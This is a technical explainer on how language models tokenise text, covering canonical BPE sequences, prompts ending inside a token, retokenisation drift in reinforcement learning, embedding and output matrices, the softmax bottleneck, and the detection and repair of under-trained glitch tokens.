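If the equation holds, T is canonical. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that a BPE sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so a program can check one pair at a time. The sequence lo-w-est fails because the tokeniser would have merged "lo" and "w". This check does not work for Unigram or WordPiece.

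A string of n bytes has n − 1 gaps, each of which may or may not contain a cut, so it has at most 2^(n−1) segmentations. For "lowest" the maximum is 32. Nine of these use only entries in the toy vocabulary, combining three ways of cutting "low" with three ways of cutting "est", and one of the nine is canonical. For a sentence of 100 bytes, the maximum is about 6 × 10²⁹.

This complicates the question of how probable a model considers a text. A language model assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens, by multiplying the probability of each token given those before it:

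$$P(t_1,\ldots,t_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

The exact probability of a string s is the sum over all token sequences that decode to it:

$$P(s)=\sum_{T:\,\mathrm{decode}(T)=s}P(T)$$

*Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (2018) gives the example sentence "The exoskeleton is greater". A BPE tokeniser may always split the last word into great-er, but a model that writes token by token could also produce gr-eat-er.

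*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) notes that the sum usually has too many terms to calculate. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that calculating it is #P-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast solution. Researchers normally use the probability of the canonical sequence alone. The 2024 paper found that this sequence accounts for most of the total, as one would expect of models trained on canonical text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models can still understand many non-canonical prompts, even though they rarely generate non-canonical sequences themselves.

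### Prompts that end inside a token

The approximation fails when a text ends partway through what would have been a single token. Hayase and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Hello wor", which the tokeniser of the open model OLMo2-1B encodes as "Hello" and " wor". A reader would expect "ld" next, but the model gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives the token " world" a probability of about 0.03, so adding three correct letters to the prompt makes the model about 60 times less likely to produce the word.

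This happens because " world" was always a single token in the model's training data, so " wor" never came before "ld". The token " wor" is therefore strong evidence that the word is not "world". That inference is correct for the training text but wrong when a user stops typing in the middle of the word.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem. In one of its examples, a small Llama model gives "g" a probability of 0.002 after "natural language processin". The problem also explains the common advice not to end a prompt with a space, since that space usually begins the next word's token.

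English speakers can usually avoid the problem by ending a prompt after a complete word. Chat software also avoids it, because a special token separates the user's message from the reply. Ending on a complete word is less reliable in text without spaces, in compound words and in program code. Xu and colleagues tested seven tokenisers and found that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. For boundaries between the parts of German compounds, the range was 3% to 38%. In code, more than half of the positions right after a punctuation mark were inside a token, except with Google's Gemma tokeniser, where the share was 16% to 33%.

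To measure the damage, the researchers asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and gave them the beginning of the answer. In one version, this beginning stopped at a natural boundary that fell inside a token. In the other, used for comparison, it stopped at the previous token boundary. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly, including results with two remedies.

| End of the prompt | Chinese | German | Code |
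|---|---|---|---|
| At a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every test case had a boundary inside a token, so these figures measure how serious the problem is when it occurs, not how often users encounter it. Some failures were also mild, such as choosing a different Chinese word for "in". Larger models did no better than smaller ones and were often worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns more thoroughly how the tokeniser usually splits text, and therefore gives the expected continuation a lower probability.

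### Two ways to repair the boundary

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a replacement, allowing only tokens that start with the removed text. For the prompt "Hello wor", the software removes " wor", and the model can then generate " world".

Removing one token is not always enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of prompting GPT-2 with "Hello, worl". The tokeniser splits " worl" into " wor" and "l". Token healing removes only the "l", and the most likely token that starts with "l" is "l" again. The model then continues with "wide", producing the misspelling "worlwide".

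Exact methods work with the probability of text instead of a particular token sequence:

$$P(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{P(\text{text starts with prompt + completion})}{P(\text{text starts with prompt})}$$

To calculate the probability that a text starts with a given string, a program adds up the probabilities of the token sequences that cover the string, including those whose last token extends past its end. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) proves that this sum is correct if every text has only one encoding.

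With the toy vocabulary, the tokeniser encodes the prompt "lowe" as low-e. A model trained on canonical text would then give "s" a probability near zero as the next letter, because the tokeniser would have merged "e" and "s". Suppose that after "low" the model gives "est" a probability of 0.3, "e" 0.1 and "es" almost none. The probability that the text continues from "low" to "lowe" is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The next letter is "s" if the token is "est", so the correct probability of "s" after "lowe" is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%.

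Hayase and colleagues' ByteSampler does this efficiently for BPE. Several canonical sequences may be possible near the end of a prompt, but only one is possible further back, because later text can affect BPE's cuts only over a limited distance. The program therefore has to compare alternatives only at the end. It chooses one according to its probability, and the model then continues normally. For 100-character passages, this required processing an average of 0.72 extra tokens, on top of about 23.5.

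In another test, OLMo2-1B predicted the next character of English documents cut off at random points. It was right 29.5% of the time with ordinary encoding, 71.6% with token healing and 81.6% with ByteSampler. ByteSampler is exact except that it ignores the usually small probability that the model gives to non-canonical token sequences.

It can also calculate the probability of every possible next byte at each point in a text. This is slower than normal generation, but it allows models with different vocabularies to be combined, since they all share the same 256 byte values. Hayase and colleagues averaged the predictions of three small models this way, and the combination beat the best single model on five of seven tests.

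Developers can also address the problem during training. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks while training DeepSeek-V3, so that the model would also learn from the separate pieces. DeepSeek did not publish a test of how much this helped.

### Encoding generated text again

A model generates its output one token at a time and may not produce the canonical sequence. For example, it may generate " nobody" as " no" and "body". If a program saves only the text and encodes it later, the tokeniser returns the single token " nobody".

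Decoding token IDs into text and encoding that text again rarely changes any one token, but changes somewhere in a long text are common. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with three models, one each for English, Japanese and Chinese. Among texts of 25 tokens, between 4% and 9% came back with different IDs. Among texts of 400 tokens, the share was 53% in English, 34% in Japanese and 66% in Chinese, although fewer than one token in 200 was affected. If each token independently had a 0.2% chance of a mismatch, 55% of 400-token texts would contain at least one.

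Mismatches also have causes other than alternative cuts. The English model, Llama-2-7b, often wrote special tokens that the round trip did not preserve. The other two models often wrote tokens containing only part of a character, and this kind of mismatch can disappear when the model writes the rest of the character.

Readers never notice these differences, but they matter when developers train a model on its own outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes the tokens chosen in good answers more likely. *No More Retokenization Drift* (Agent Lightning team, vLLM blog, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "HAVING" as H-AVING. If the training program encodes the saved text as HAV-ING, it adjusts the probabilities of two tokens that the model never chose. It also calculates the probabilities of all later tokens from a different context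 than the one the model had.

The problem is most common with agents, in which a model repeatedly calls tools such as a search engine or a command line. The software that connects the parts usually exchanges text. The vLLM post describes two further ways in which the IDs can change:

- The software converts a tool call into structured data and later back into text, which may alter its spacing. It may even correct a mistake in the call, so that training never discourages the model from making it.
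- Different programs may use slightly different chat templates for the same model. Microsoft's *serving llm*, a guide for users of Agent Lightning, also warns that identical requests can reach the model as different tokens.

The Agent Lightning team links these mismatches to unstable training but is tentative about how they cause it. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* also lists re-encoding the text as a cause of differences between the probabilities calculated during generation and those calculated during training.

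The solution is to save the IDs. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the exact IDs of the prompt and the reply together with the text. For longer tasks, LMSYS describes training software that keeps one list of IDs, encodes only new messages and appends their IDs. The software can then train on a whole task as one sequence instead of processing the earlier conversation again for every reply. LMSYS estimates that this reduces the computation about tenfold for a typical programming task, which takes 30 to 50 calls to the model.

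## How token IDs become vectors and how vectors become predictions

The model turns each token ID into a vector, called an embedding, by copying the row with that number from the embedding matrix E. This table of learned numbers has one row for each of the V entries in the vocabulary, and each row contains d numbers, where d is the length of the vectors the model works with. In the toy vocabulary, the token IDs for "lowest" are 13 and 11, so the model copies row 13 and then row 11.

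This lookup is equivalent to a matrix multiplication. A one-hot vector has V entries, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the position of the token's ID. Multiplying it by E picks out a single row. With three tokens (IDs 0, 1 and 2) and d = 2, the calculation for token 1 might be:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-1.1\\0.7&0.4\\-0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

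In practice, programs skip the multiplication and copy the row. But the equation shows that IDs are only labels, because the size of an ID never enters the calculation. If a developer swapped the IDs of "low" and "est" and also swapped their rows in the model's tables, the model would behave exactly as before. Any similarity between two tokens has to be encoded in their rows.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 vocabulary entries and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its embedding matrix contains 128,256 × 4,096, or about 525 million, numbers. A separate output matrix of the same size brings the total to 1.05 billion, roughly 13% of the model's parameters. The size of each matrix depends only on the vocabulary size and the vector length, so a smaller model can have a larger matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has 201,088 entries and vectors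 of 2,880 numbers, while Google's Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 entries and vectors of 2,304. Gemma's embedding matrix therefore contains about 590 million numbers, slightly more than the 579 million in GPT-OSS-120B's.

### Scoring every possible next token

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The vector at the last position after the last layer is the final state, h. To predict the next token, the model compares h with the rows of the output matrix U, which also has V rows of d numbers. It multiplies each number in h by the corresponding number in row u_i and adds up the products. The result is the token's score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

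$$z_i=u_i\cdot h,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has only four words in its vocabulary, d is 2 and the final state is (2, 1).

| Token | Output row | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 3% |
| woman | (0, 1) | 1 | 9% |
| king | (1, 0) | 2 | 24% |
| queen | (1, 1) | 3 | 64% |

Tokens with similar output rows get similar scores in every context. Miyashita looked for the directions in which the rows of output matrices vary most, and listed the tokens furthest along each one. In Gemma-2-2B, the tokens listed for the strongest direction were mainly English words containing the long "s" of old printed books. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, those listed for several directions were Korean characters that shared little except their script. Tokens can therefore have similar rows because they occur in the same kind of text, even if their meanings differ.

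A model needs only one row of E to read a token, but every row of U to predict one. *VocabTailor* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to run small models on devices with little memory. It keeps the embedding matrix in cheaper memory and loads only part of the output matrix onto the graphics processor: the rows for tokens in the prompt, plus a fixed list for the task. This works because outputs often reuse tokens from the prompt. In a summarisation task, an average of 61.9% of the tokens in the summary also appeared in the prompt. Across five tasks, the method reduced the memory needed for the two matrices by up to 99% with little or no loss in performance, although the model can't write a token whose output row isn't loaded.

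### How training moves the rows

Both matrices start out as random numbers. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, c. In terms of the scores:

$$L=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_i is p_i. The term −z_c contributes −1 if token i is the correct one and 0 otherwise. If y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, then

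$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i$$

Since z_i is u_i · h, its derivative with respect to u_i is h, which gives the gradient for an output row:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=(p_i-y_i)\,h$$

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the other way. The correct token's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to that token's probability. If "king" is correct in the four-word example, p − y is −0.76 for "king" and 0.64 for "queen". With a step size of 0.1, the row for "king" moves from (1, 0) to about (1.15, 0.08), and the row for "queen" from (1, 1) to (0.87, 0.94). After all four rows have moved, the same final state gives "king" a probability of 37% instead of 24%.

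Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every output row receives a gradient at every position in the text. An input row affects the loss only if its token occurs in the batch, the set of texts the model processes in one training step. If the token is absent, the row's gradient is zero. If the token occurs several times, the row receives the sum of the gradients from each position.

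### A token that never occurs

If a token is in the vocabulary but never appears in the training text, and the model has separate input and output matrices, the token's input row never receives a gradient. The row keeps its random starting values unless the training recipe also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, as many do. With the settings that Altıntaş and colleagues used for their fourteen models, this shrinking would reduce an unused row to less than 1% of its original length, assuming it applied to embeddings.

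The token's output row does move. Its y is always 0, so at each position t, training with step size η subtracts a multiple of the final state:

$$u_i^{\text{end}}=u_i^{\text{start}}-\eta\sum_t p_{i,t}\,h_t$$

Early in training, every token has a probability of about 1/V, so the rows of all unused tokens receive almost the same pushes and move in almost the same direction. The pushes weaken as a token's probability falls. Common training methods such as Adam rescale the steps, so the rows move different distances from those the formula gives. But no text ever pulls an unused token's row towards a final state, so the model learns not to write the token without learning where it would belong.

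If the two matrices are one shared table, these updates also change the token's embedding from its random starting values, but the result reflects only that the token was never the correct answer. With either design, when a user types the token, the model receives a vector that carries no information about the token's meaning. This is one cause of glitch tokens.

### One shared matrix or two

Weight tying means using the same matrix for input and output. Press and Wolf introduced it in 2017 for recurrent networks, an older type of language model, and found that it improved predictions while reducing the number of parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces how it became standard in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, then became less common in larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share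 the matrix, while those with 8 billion or more use separate ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium-sized models that still use weight tying.

One reason not to share a single matrix between input and output is that the parameters saved matter less as models grow. Sharing would remove 37% of the parameters of Pythia-70M, but less than 5% of those of Pythia-2.8B. The other reason is that a row that works well for representing a token as input may not work well for predicting it.

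Lopardo and colleagues trained a version of the open model OLMo-1B with a matrix shared between input and output, and found that about 70% of the gradient signal during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. In a version with separate matrices, the output rows also changed faster than the input rows. After 20,000 steps, the output rows' average cosine similarity to their starting values was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input rows (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). One would expect this if every output row is updated at every position, while an input row is updated only when its token appears.

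After training, the shared matrix was more similar to a separate output matrix (0.72) than to a separate input matrix (0.53), as measured once the researchers had aligned the matrices. To test whether the gradients caused this, they multiplied the input-side gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the predicted direction but very small, and they brought no consistent improvement on tests.

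The evidence that sharing one matrix between input and output favours the output side is stronger than the evidence that this harms the finished model. Lopardo and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the two OLMo versions in their main comparison were trained on somewhat different data. They also acknowledge that later layers may compensate for poor embeddings. But they cite earlier work by Chung and others, in which separate matrices improved average scores on a multilingual benchmark, so there is little reason to share the matrix in a large model.

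### Assembling a word from its pieces

A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, which is a problem when the token means little by itself. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits into n-ort-he-astern. None of these pieces corresponds to "north" or "east".

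The model's layers have to combine the pieces of a split word. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already there. Since a position can't draw on later ones, the last piece of a word is the first place where the model has the whole word available.

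In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents a whole word at the position of its last token. They took words with their own token, such as "cats", split them at random into pieces such as ca-ts, and gave them to Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers. At layer 15, the last piece's vector was closest to the original word's embedding in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced typos instead, this happened in about 40% of cases.

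Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector for the last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were an embedding, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. They conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. For 22.6% of the words, no layer produced a vector that worked. They suggest that these words may be missing from the lexicon, but the model may also know some of them in a form that this prompt cannot recover.

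They proposed that attention collects the pieces and the feed-forward networks then retrieve the word, as if from a memory. To test this, they split words such as "eating" into eat-ing and removed the feed-forward updates that matched the full word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates made little difference. When a country's name was split in two, the model named its capital correctly 88% of the time, which fell to 74% with random removals and 41% with targeted ones.

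Feucht and colleagues found a different sign of the same process. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Neil Young", the model's vector loses information about the tokens that make up the word or name. They interpret this "erasure" as evidence that the model has begun to treat the group as one unit.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) located the process more precisely by comparing pairs of split words in Llama-2-7b. When the model reads po-or, its vector near the end of the network closely resembles the one for "poor" as a single token. When it reads err-or, the resemblance to "error" is much weaker. The researchers then reran err-or, replacing the second layer's attention output at "or" with the output from the po-or run, and the final vector moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed an average of 53% of the gap to the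 successful run. In a related comparison, it had about eight times as much effect on split words as on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

Other pairs had the same first piece, such as fo-lder and fo-od. Replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap in these pairs, whereas replacing the feed-forward network's output in the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries information about the first piece to the second, and the feed-forward network combines the two.

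This happens many layers earlier than the peak Kaplan and colleagues found, but the studies measured different things. The information needed to build the word can be present after two or three layers, while a close resemblance to the word's embedding develops later.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Models whose attention uses the distance between tokens, such as the Llama family, needed one to five layers, while those that add a learned vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. Longer words needed surprisingly few extra layers. In Llama-2-7b, a word split into six pieces needed about four more than a word split into two, because the positions in between passed information along.

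The two studies disagree about whether the feed-forward network retrieves a stored word. Busigin and Pinter scaled the network's output by different amounts and found that the result changed smoothly, which they say rules out discrete retrieval. But scaling a retrieved vector could also have a smooth effect, and Kaplan and colleagues had described their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word. The evidence about where the pieces are combined is therefore stronger than the evidence against retrieval.

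Assembly sometimes fails, even when the split looks sensible. When "advanced" is split as ad-vanced, Llama-2-7b predicts much the same next tokens as it does after "advanced". When the split is advance-d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. Busigin and Pinter could usually predict such failures from the vector after the third layer. Given one of the best-assembled words and one of the worst, their measure ranked them correctly 94% of the time.

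Their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it provides no direct evidence about names and technical terms that are always split. For those terms, the repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues is better evidence that models can form a whole word, but it does not identify the mechanism.

### Predictions that one vector cannot express

By the time the model scores the next token, everything it has worked out about the text is in the d numbers of the final state. In the four-word example, the output rows for "man" and "queen" add up to (1, 1), as do those for "woman" and "king". Whatever the final state, the scores of the two pairs must therefore have the same sum, which means that

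$$p_{\text{man}}\times p_{\text{queen}}=p_{\text{woman}}\times p_{\text{king}}$$

Suppose a story has introduced a king and a woman, and the next word is equally likely to be either. The model should give "king" and "woman" 50% each, but it can't, because the product of their probabilities must equal the product for "man" and "queen". If "king" and "woman" each had 40%, their product would be 0.16. "Man" and "queen" would share the remaining 20%, so their product could be at most 0.01. The highest probability that "king" and "woman" can both have is 25%, and "man" and "queen" are then just as likely. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) uses the same four words to illustrate the problem.

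Different output rows would allow this prediction, but as long as d is 2, they would rule out another. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved the general result. Imagine a table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each of N contexts and a column for each token. Each entry is

$$\log p_i=u_i\cdot h-\log\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h}$$

The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. The first term is the product of an N × d table and a d × V table, so its rank is at most d. The second term is the same for every token in a given context, so subtracting it raises the rank by at most one. The whole table therefore has rank at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities of a language have a higher rank, no setting of the parameters can reproduce them all, however powerful the earlier layers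 are.

The log-probabilities must satisfy at least V − d − 1 fixed equations in every context. The four-word model has one such equation, and Llama 3.1 8B has at least 124,159.

Yang and colleagues argued that natural language probably has a high rank because the next word depends on context in so many ways. Their remedy, a mixture of softmaxes, calculates several sets of probabilities from different vectors and averages them. In the example, one vector could give almost all the probability to "king" and another could give it to "woman", so each word would average nearly 50%. On a small collection of news text, the mixture reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This does not show that easing the rank limit was the only cause of the improvement. Vectors at the time also had only a few hundred numbers.

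Larger vectors make the limit much less restrictive for likely tokens. Unless output rows happen to line up, as they do in the four-word example, each equation must involve at least d + 2 tokens, or 4,098 in Llama 3.1 8B. Any smaller group of tokens can then have any relative probabilities, though the model must also keep all other tokens' probabilities low. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities*, show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. They question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

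Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to match the most likely token's correct probability to any desired accuracy, whatever the vocabulary size. They also cite Grivas and others on tokens that can never be the model's first choice because of where their output rows lie. Such tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice. The main errors are therefore likely to be among improbable tokens, which programs often exclude when generating text.

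### The same bottleneck during training

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm by restricting what the rest of the model can learn. At each position, the prediction error p − y has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The output rows receive all of it, but the earlier layers receive only its effect on the final state:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,u_i$$

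The four errors in the four-word example become two numbers, −0.12 and 0.73, and the 128,256 errors in Llama 3.1 8B become 4,096 numbers. If two patterns of error produce the same numbers, the earlier layers receive the same correction for both.

Godey and Artzi measured this loss in five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. Between 95% and 99% of the length of the error signal lay in directions that the output matrix cancels. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so the surviving part still has about 14% to 31% of the original length. A random matrix of the same shape as Llama 3.1 8B's output matrix would preserve about 18%, so trained output matrices seem to do little to protect the signal. Godey and Artzi found that a relatively small number of well-chosen directions could capture 50% to 70% of the signal.

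To test the effect on learning, researchers trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same layers but compressed the final state to different widths, from 32 to 4,096 numbers, before scoring the tokens. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss about 16 times faster. Even going from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers raised the average test score by 0.55 points. But a narrower final state also restricts the predictions a model can express, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect on learning.

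A second experiment used an artificial language in which every text consists of one repeated symbol. A model with vectors of 576 numbers can easily express the right predictions, so any failure must come from training. A trained model repeated its starting symbol correctly when the language had 16,384 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate the researchers tried. However, the amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary (1,024 symbols) and only about 300 times in the largest. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from having fewer examples of each symbol.

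A mixture of softmaxes does not remove this bottleneck, because the correction still has to pass through a final state of d numbers. Godey and Artzi also tried three changes to training, including an extra penalty when updates to the scores differed too much from the full error signal. All three slowed the models' learning.

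## Vocabulary entries that training hardly touched

Some vocabulary entries occur so rarely in a model's training text that the model learns almost nothing about them. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, published in 2023 by Cooper (under the name Rumbelow) and Watkins, described a set of tokens that made OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. When a user asked text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3 line, to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". It described curry when asked about "TheNitrome", but correctly described a game developer when the name was written with a space, as "The Nitrome". Some of the tokens also produced varying answers at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable token.

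Cooper and Watkins noticed these glitch tokens while clustering embeddings, because the tokens' embeddings lay unusually close to the average of all embeddings. One would expect this if training had barely moved them from their small random starting values.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is the username of a Reddit user. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a forum post, found no occurrence of it in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. Neighbouring vocabulary entries suggest that the tokeniser's training text included scraped Reddit pages. Like "xqj" in the toy corpus, the username was probably frequent in the tokeniser's training text but almost absent from the model's.

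Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provide broader evidence for this explanation. They tested the most suspicious 2% of vocabulary entries in many models, including pairs of models with identical or nearly identical vocabularies.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
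| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the dataset they trained the model on, and almost every entry was usable. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary but trained on other text, and the number of bad entries rose to 178. The models differ in other ways too, but the number of bad entries also rose when GPT-J's developers reused GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a bad entry in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. Their test is strict, so this doesn't rule out the milder oddities that Cooper and Watkins reported in GPT-2.

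### Fragments left over from merging

A token can also be rare because a longer token replaces it nearly everywhere, as "est" replaced "es" in the toy corpus. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition" as well as " practitioner" and " practitioners", which were built from it. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* counted the two longer tokens 9,942 and 14,646 times in OpenWebText, but " practition" only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. The model therefore learned little about " practition", although that sequence of letters is common in its training text.

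The post's author found that "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, also behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, while " volunte", with 34, did not. A few dozen occurrences may therefore be enough to prevent the worst behaviour in a model of that size, though the test covered only a handful of tokens.

Token IDs can help identify such fragments, because BPE numbers its entries in the order it creates them. If a fragment occurs almost only inside one longer string, it appears about as often as that string, so BPE creates the two one right after the other. For example, "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" have the consecutive IDs 40240 to 40242. This method misses " practition", whose ID is thousands of places before those of the two words built from it. Both words contributed to its count, which made it frequent enough to merge early.

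### What the detection methods measure

Land and Bartolo rank tokens by their learned vectors. If a model has separate input and output matrices, they measure the length of each input row, which is usually small for unused tokens. If the model shares one matrix, they use the common direction of unused tokens' rows instead. They average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as bytes that never occur in UTF-8, and calculate how far each row u_i points away from that average, u_ref:

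$$C_i = 1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The result is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles, so low values are suspicious. This version needs a person to supply the list of unused tokens.

The second step tests whether the model can repeat each candidate token. The program builds prompts that would lead a model to repeat any ordinary token, and confirms a candidate as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all of them. On OLMo, whose developers supplied token counts, the rankings followed token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, only slightly more than testing the top 2% had. Across the models tested, the method typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

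The vectors and the repetition test can give different results, because the vectors show how much training changed a token, while the test shows whether the model can write it. In Jamba, a model from AI21, the vectors show that the marker for the start of a text was common in training. But when prompted to repeat the marker, the model gave it a probability of only about one in 100 million, presumably because it had appeared only as an input.

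GlitchHunter, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, clusters tokens with similar embeddings and concentrates the search on clusters where glitch tokens turn up. This works only to the extent that a model's glitch tokens resemble each other.

GlitchMiner, by Wu and colleagues, searches for uncertainty instead. It asks the model to repeat a token and calculates the entropy of the prediction:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

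The entropy H is close to zero when the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, and about 10 bits when it divides the probability evenly among 1,000 tokens. The program can calculate how small changes to an embedding would affect H and use this to choose promising tokens to try next, without testing the whole vocabulary. The search could miss a token that the model confidently mistakes for another, because H would be low.

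### Why counts differ so much

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, define glitch tokens much more broadly. They asked each model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it character by character and count its characters. An entry counted as a glitch token if the model failed at least one of these tasks.

| Tasks included | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
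| Repetition and spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Repetition, spelling and length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with a vocabulary of the same size. The spelling and length tasks explain part of the difference, but the repetition task alone still gives 21 times as many. Judging by OLMo, testing only the top 2% does not explain the rest. The main reason is probably that the two studies define failure differently. Tang and colleagues count a token as failing after one wrong answer to one prompt, even if the correct token was a close second, while Land and Bartolo require the correct token to be very improbable in every prompt. Tang and colleagues also require a byte-for-byte match and include tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo exclude.

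Failing the spelling test is weak evidence of an under-trained vector, because a model may have learned a word's meaning and use but not its letters. Llama 3.1 70B has 15,878 glitch tokens by the three-task definition, 6,148 fewer than the 8B model, although the two share a vocabulary and Meta presumably trained them on much the same text. Each token should therefore have been about equally frequent in training for both, so some of the 8B model's failures must reflect its ability rather than the rarity of the tokens.

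Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so the failures are specific to certain tokens and don't simply show that the models can't count. That is true, but a long word is harder to count than a short one even if both are common. The repair methods they compared ranked the same under all three definitions, so their conclusions about repair depend less on this question than their counts do.

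### Repairing the input

Deleting the merge rule that produces a glitch token makes the tokeniser leave the token's pieces separate, but doing this for all glitch tokens at once can create more of them than it repairs. When Tang and colleagues tried it in Llama 3.1 8B, it repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, this meant about 8,100 repairs and 10,300 new failures, and the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

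The damage occurs because the tokeniser builds some normal tokens from glitch tokens. In Qwen's vocabulary, for example, it builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on it. Deleting further rules, so that the pieces were also split, did more damage to normal tokens. It helped some glitch tokens and harmed others, and no single depth of deletion was best for both models.

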